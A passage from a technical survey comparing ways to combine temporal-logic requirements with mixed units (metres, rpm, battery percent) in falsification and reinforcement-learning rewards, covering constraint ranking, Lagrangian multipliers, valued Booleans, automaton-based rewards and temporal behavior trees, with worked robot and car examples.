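Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020), in *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, maximize the robustness of one requirement and constrain the robustness of the others only to be positive. They search for an input that satisfies every part of a formula. This is closer to policy training than falsification is, but it produces one fixed sequence of inputs instead of a policy that reacts to what happens.

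Their main example is a new car's break-in procedure. Within 30 seconds the car must reach third gear while the engine stays at or below 2400 rpm and the speed at or below 60. These requirements conflict, because a higher gear usually comes with more speed and rpm. Sato and colleagues compare three candidate inputs:

| Candidate | Engine margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Ordinary robustness | Rank score (lower is better) |
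|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1400 | 59.9 | −2 | **−2** | 7 |
| 2 | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | **5** |
| 3 | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

Candidate 1 holds the brake down, never uses the throttle, and falls two gears short. Candidate 2 meets two requirements and exceeds the limit in the third by only 9 rpm. Ordinary robustness ranks Candidate 1 first because it compares the margins as plain numbers, and 2 is smaller than 9.

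The rank score comes from an existing method, multiple constraint ranking. With the engine requirement as the objective, the method ranks the candidates on engine margin, on the shortfall in each constraint and on the number of violated constraints, then adds up each candidate's places. (If no candidate in the group satisfies all the constraints, the method leaves out the objective.) Candidate 2 comes second on the engine and first on everything else, for a total of 5. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would not change these places. Exceeding a constraint does not improve a candidate's score, because all the candidates that satisfy it share first place.

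The remaining choice is which requirement to use as the objective. Sato and colleagues tried each one and reported the best and the worst. For the break-in task, with 20 attempts at each limit, these were the successes:

| Engine limit | Ordinary robustness | Ranking, engine as objective | Ranking, gear as objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 rpm | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2400 rpm | 7 | 19 | 6 |
| 2300 rpm | 0 | 9 | 0 |

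(The first column of results uses the same implementation of the search algorithm as the ranking method.)

So the benefit of ranking ranged from large to none depending on the chosen objective, though the choice mattered less on Sato and colleagues' other specifications. They advise picking the requirement that seems hardest to satisfy, and leave a method for choosing it to future work.

Adding up ranks also creates an exchange rate, which depends on the other runs being compared. Suppose run P misses its clearance limit by 0.10 m and its battery limit by 6 points, while run Q misses them by 0.20 m and 5 points. Each ranks first once and second once, so they tie. If a third run misses by 0.15 m and 7 points, Q drops to third on clearance while P stays second on battery, so P wins. A learning algorithm that compares episodes in batches, like the one for the toast-placing robot, could in principle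 use such ranks, but an episode's reward would then depend on which others were in its batch.

#### Multipliers that adapt

Reinforcement learning often handles constraints with the Lagrangian method, which learns the weights during training. Suppose the delivery robot has a task reward for speed, and its clearance and battery margins must each average at least zero over many runs. The learner maximizes

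task reward + λ₁ × clearance margin + λ₂ × battery margin

and after each batch of episodes it adjusts both multipliers:

new λ = max(0, λ − step size × average margin)

If the robot runs short of battery, the average margin is negative and λ₂ rises until the penalty for breaking the limit exceeds the reward gained by breaking it. If the robot has battery to spare, λ₂ falls. If λ₂ reaches zero, further surplus adds nothing to the reward.

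Once the multipliers settle, the unit no longer matters, because a margin 100 times larger ends up with a multiplier 100 times smaller. But the unit affects how quickly they settle. Suppose the robot finishes 6 points short on average and the step size is 0.1. In percent, the margin is −6, so λ₂ and the penalty per missing point both rise by 0.6. As a fraction, the margin is −0.06, so λ₂ rises by 0.006. Since one point is now 0.01, the penalty per missing point rises by only 0.00006. The adjustment is 10,000 times slower with fractions because the factor of 100 enters both the update and the penalty.

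In a training run of a few hundred updates, the battery constraint has almost no effect. But a multiplier that rises too fast can make the policy swing between ignoring a limit and putting it above everything else. The designer can divide each margin by a scale or give each constraint its own step size. Either fix means choosing scales again, but a poor choice does less harm.

Averaging can hide broken rules, whatever units the margins use. Suppose going round the pallet leaves a clearance margin of 1.0 m. A robot that squeezes past on half its deliveries and goes round on the other half has average margins of 0.4 m and 17 battery points. Both constraints hold, but every delivery breaks a rule. A better constraint limits how often runs fail, such as "at most 5 percent of deliveries break the battery rule". A failure rate has no physical unit, so the steps no longer depend on how the software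 stores the battery level. The designer has to choose the 5 percent and loses the partial credit for near misses, at least in that term.

### Adding instead of taking the minimum

*Valued Booleans* pair a true-or-false value with a number that shows how convincingly the statement is true or false. Claessen, Smallbone and colleagues introduced them in *Using Valued Booleans to Find Simpler Counterexamples in Random Testing* (2018) for simplifying failed tests. Their heater controller had to keep a room within 1°C of its setting once the setting had been steady for 50 minutes. When a tool simplified a failing test using only true and false, the resulting test left the room out of range for a single simulation step, which an engineer might dismiss as a glitch. A severity score that adds up the error over time prevented this.

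The additive "and" works like this, where x and y are the sizes of the two margins:

| Parts | Result |
|---|---|
| Both true | True, 1/(1/x + 1/y) |
| One false | False, with the size of the false part |
| Both false | False, x + y |

The first line is the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. The result is always below the smaller margin but rises if either margin rises, so no satisfied part is completely masked in a successful run. Unlike a plain sum, it also limits how much a surplus in one margin can raise the score. With y fixed at 0.2, the score approaches 0.2 as x grows.

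The ranking still depends on the units. If the delivery robot's requirements keep their ordinary minima and maxima over time and the additive "and" joins them, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.34 with the battery in percent. With the battery as a fraction, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.04. The battery margin affects A's score in both versions, but an extra percentage point of charge adds only 0.000016 with the battery in percent, about a fiftieth of what it adds with the battery as a fraction. Either amount is unlikely to have a noticeable effect on learning.

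Claessen and colleagues provide an operator that multiplies the margin of one part of a formula by a constant, for use when two margins "may be wildly different". The tester chooses the constant and so has to decide how much of one margin is worth a given amount of the other. Repeating a requirement in the formula also changes the score, halving the requirement's value if it is satisfied and doubling it if it is violated, so stating the clearance rule twice is a hidden way of weighting it.

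The additive "always" can reward needless clearance too. For a satisfied requirement, the score is 1 divided by the integral of 1/margin over time. A robot with a clearance margin of 0.2 m for 10 seconds and 1 m for 30 seconds scores 1/(50 + 30) = 0.0125. A robot with margins of 0.15 m and 5 m over the same periods scores higher, 1/(66.7 + 6) = 0.0138, even though it passes closer to the obstacle. Claessen and colleagues let the tester choose the ordinary or the additive version for each operator. If two aircraft must stay 1000 m apart, a tester who cares about their closest approach and not about how long they were too close can choose the ordinary version.

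One of their definitions, which multiplies the margin of P by 1000 in an "if P then Q" rule, would be harmful in a reward. It pushes a falsifier to trigger the rule before trying to break it, but it would reward a policy for staying away from the trigger. In the rule for the bowl-pushing arm, never touching the bowl would earn a reward of about 80,000 instead of 80.

Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, compared the additive and ordinary versions in falsification. The additive version did better on a rule that limits engine speed in fourth gear at medium throttle, while the ordinary version did better on a rule that combines vehicle speed with engine speed. Both rules mix unlike signals, so mixed units alone don't predict which version works better. For several specifications, a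 constant score of 100 for true and −100 for false did as well as one of the two versions. On an electronic modulator with three limits, one limit was much easier to break than the others, and information about the other two only made the search less focused. None of these tests changed a unit while holding everything else fixed.

### Rewarding progress through the formula

Bozkurt and colleagues translate an STL formula into an automaton, a diagram whose locations record which parts of the formula the robot has completed or broken. The reward depends on whether the robot is in an accepting location, so computing it never requires taking the minimum of two margins.

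The reward still uses margins, but a function h converts each predicate's margin separately into the probability that the predicate would hold if the measurement contained some random error. In the paper's worked example, h is 0.5 plus the margin, limited to between 0 and 1, so a robot 0.1 inside the edge of its target region gets a probability of 0.6. The automaton spreads this probability over its locations and splits it equally where an "and" starts separate branches. The reward is proportional to the share of probability in accepting locations.

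The width of h is a scale, so the result depends on the units of the margins. If the delivery robot's reward used the same h for every predicate, trajectory A's battery margins of 40 to 48 points would all count as certain successes. As fractions, the same margins are 0.48, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.40, which give probabilities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90. "Always" needs all five, so only 0.73 of the probability remains in the accepting location, although the battery never falls below 60 percent. More frequent readings would reduce that share further. A very narrow h makes the unit irrelevant, because each predicate counts as either true or false, but it also removes the credit for near misses.

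The designer can choose a width for each predicate from the accuracy of its sensor, such as 5 cm for distance and one point for battery. An engineer can measure a sensor's accuracy, but not how many battery points a metre of clearance is worth. The equal split at each "and" is still a weighting that the formula doesn't state. The experiments don't test how well the method handles mixed units, since every predicate in them concerns the same one-dimensional signal.

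Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, put STL formulas at the leaves of a tree whose branches combine subtasks in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or by repetition. Training starts with single subtasks and works up to the full tree. While the robot practises one subtask with one predicate, that predicate's margin is not compared with any other. The later stages reintroduce the minima and therefore the masking, which they acknowledge for parallel branches.

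They add two terms to the reward to address this. The first sums the progress of every parallel branch, so an improvement in a masked branch still earns reward. It works as a potential that ends at zero, so mixed units in this sum could slow learning but not change the objective. The second term, which does change the objective, is a hinge penalty added at every step for each safety rule the robot is breaking. With a shared coefficient and the battery in percent, a second with the battery 6 points too low would be penalized 30 times as heavily as a second spent 0.2 m too close to a shelf.

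When learning stalls, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's method retrains on the subtask with the lowest robustness. For a robot that had to reach a shelf and then charge to 80 percent, this would mean comparing metres with percentage points. They report that a plain robustness reward never solved their continuous task of reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, while their method satisfied it in 64 percent of test episodes. Different units can't explain that gap, because the experiments use only distances. They also concede that the added terms require extra tuning.

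| Method | Information required | Remaining choice | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | A weight for each part | The unit behind each weight | A change of unit can reverse the decision |
| Ranked rules | An order, and a point where each rule counts as met | Scales for any partial credit | A tiny gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on a lower one |
| Ranked constraints | One requirement as the objective | Which requirement that is | A poor objective reduced 9 successes to none |
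| Lagrangian multipliers | A task reward and a limit for each constraint | Step sizes, which depend on units | Averages can satisfy every limit while each run breaks one |
| Additive valued Booleans | An operator type for each connective | Scaling constants | Surplus at other times can make up for a closer pass |
| Reward machines for STL | A function h for each predicate | Its width, in the predicate's own unit | Runs that satisfy a rule can lose credit for it |
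| Temporal behavior trees | A task tree and several reward coefficients | Scales inside the minima and safety penalties | Parallel branches mask each other without an extra term |
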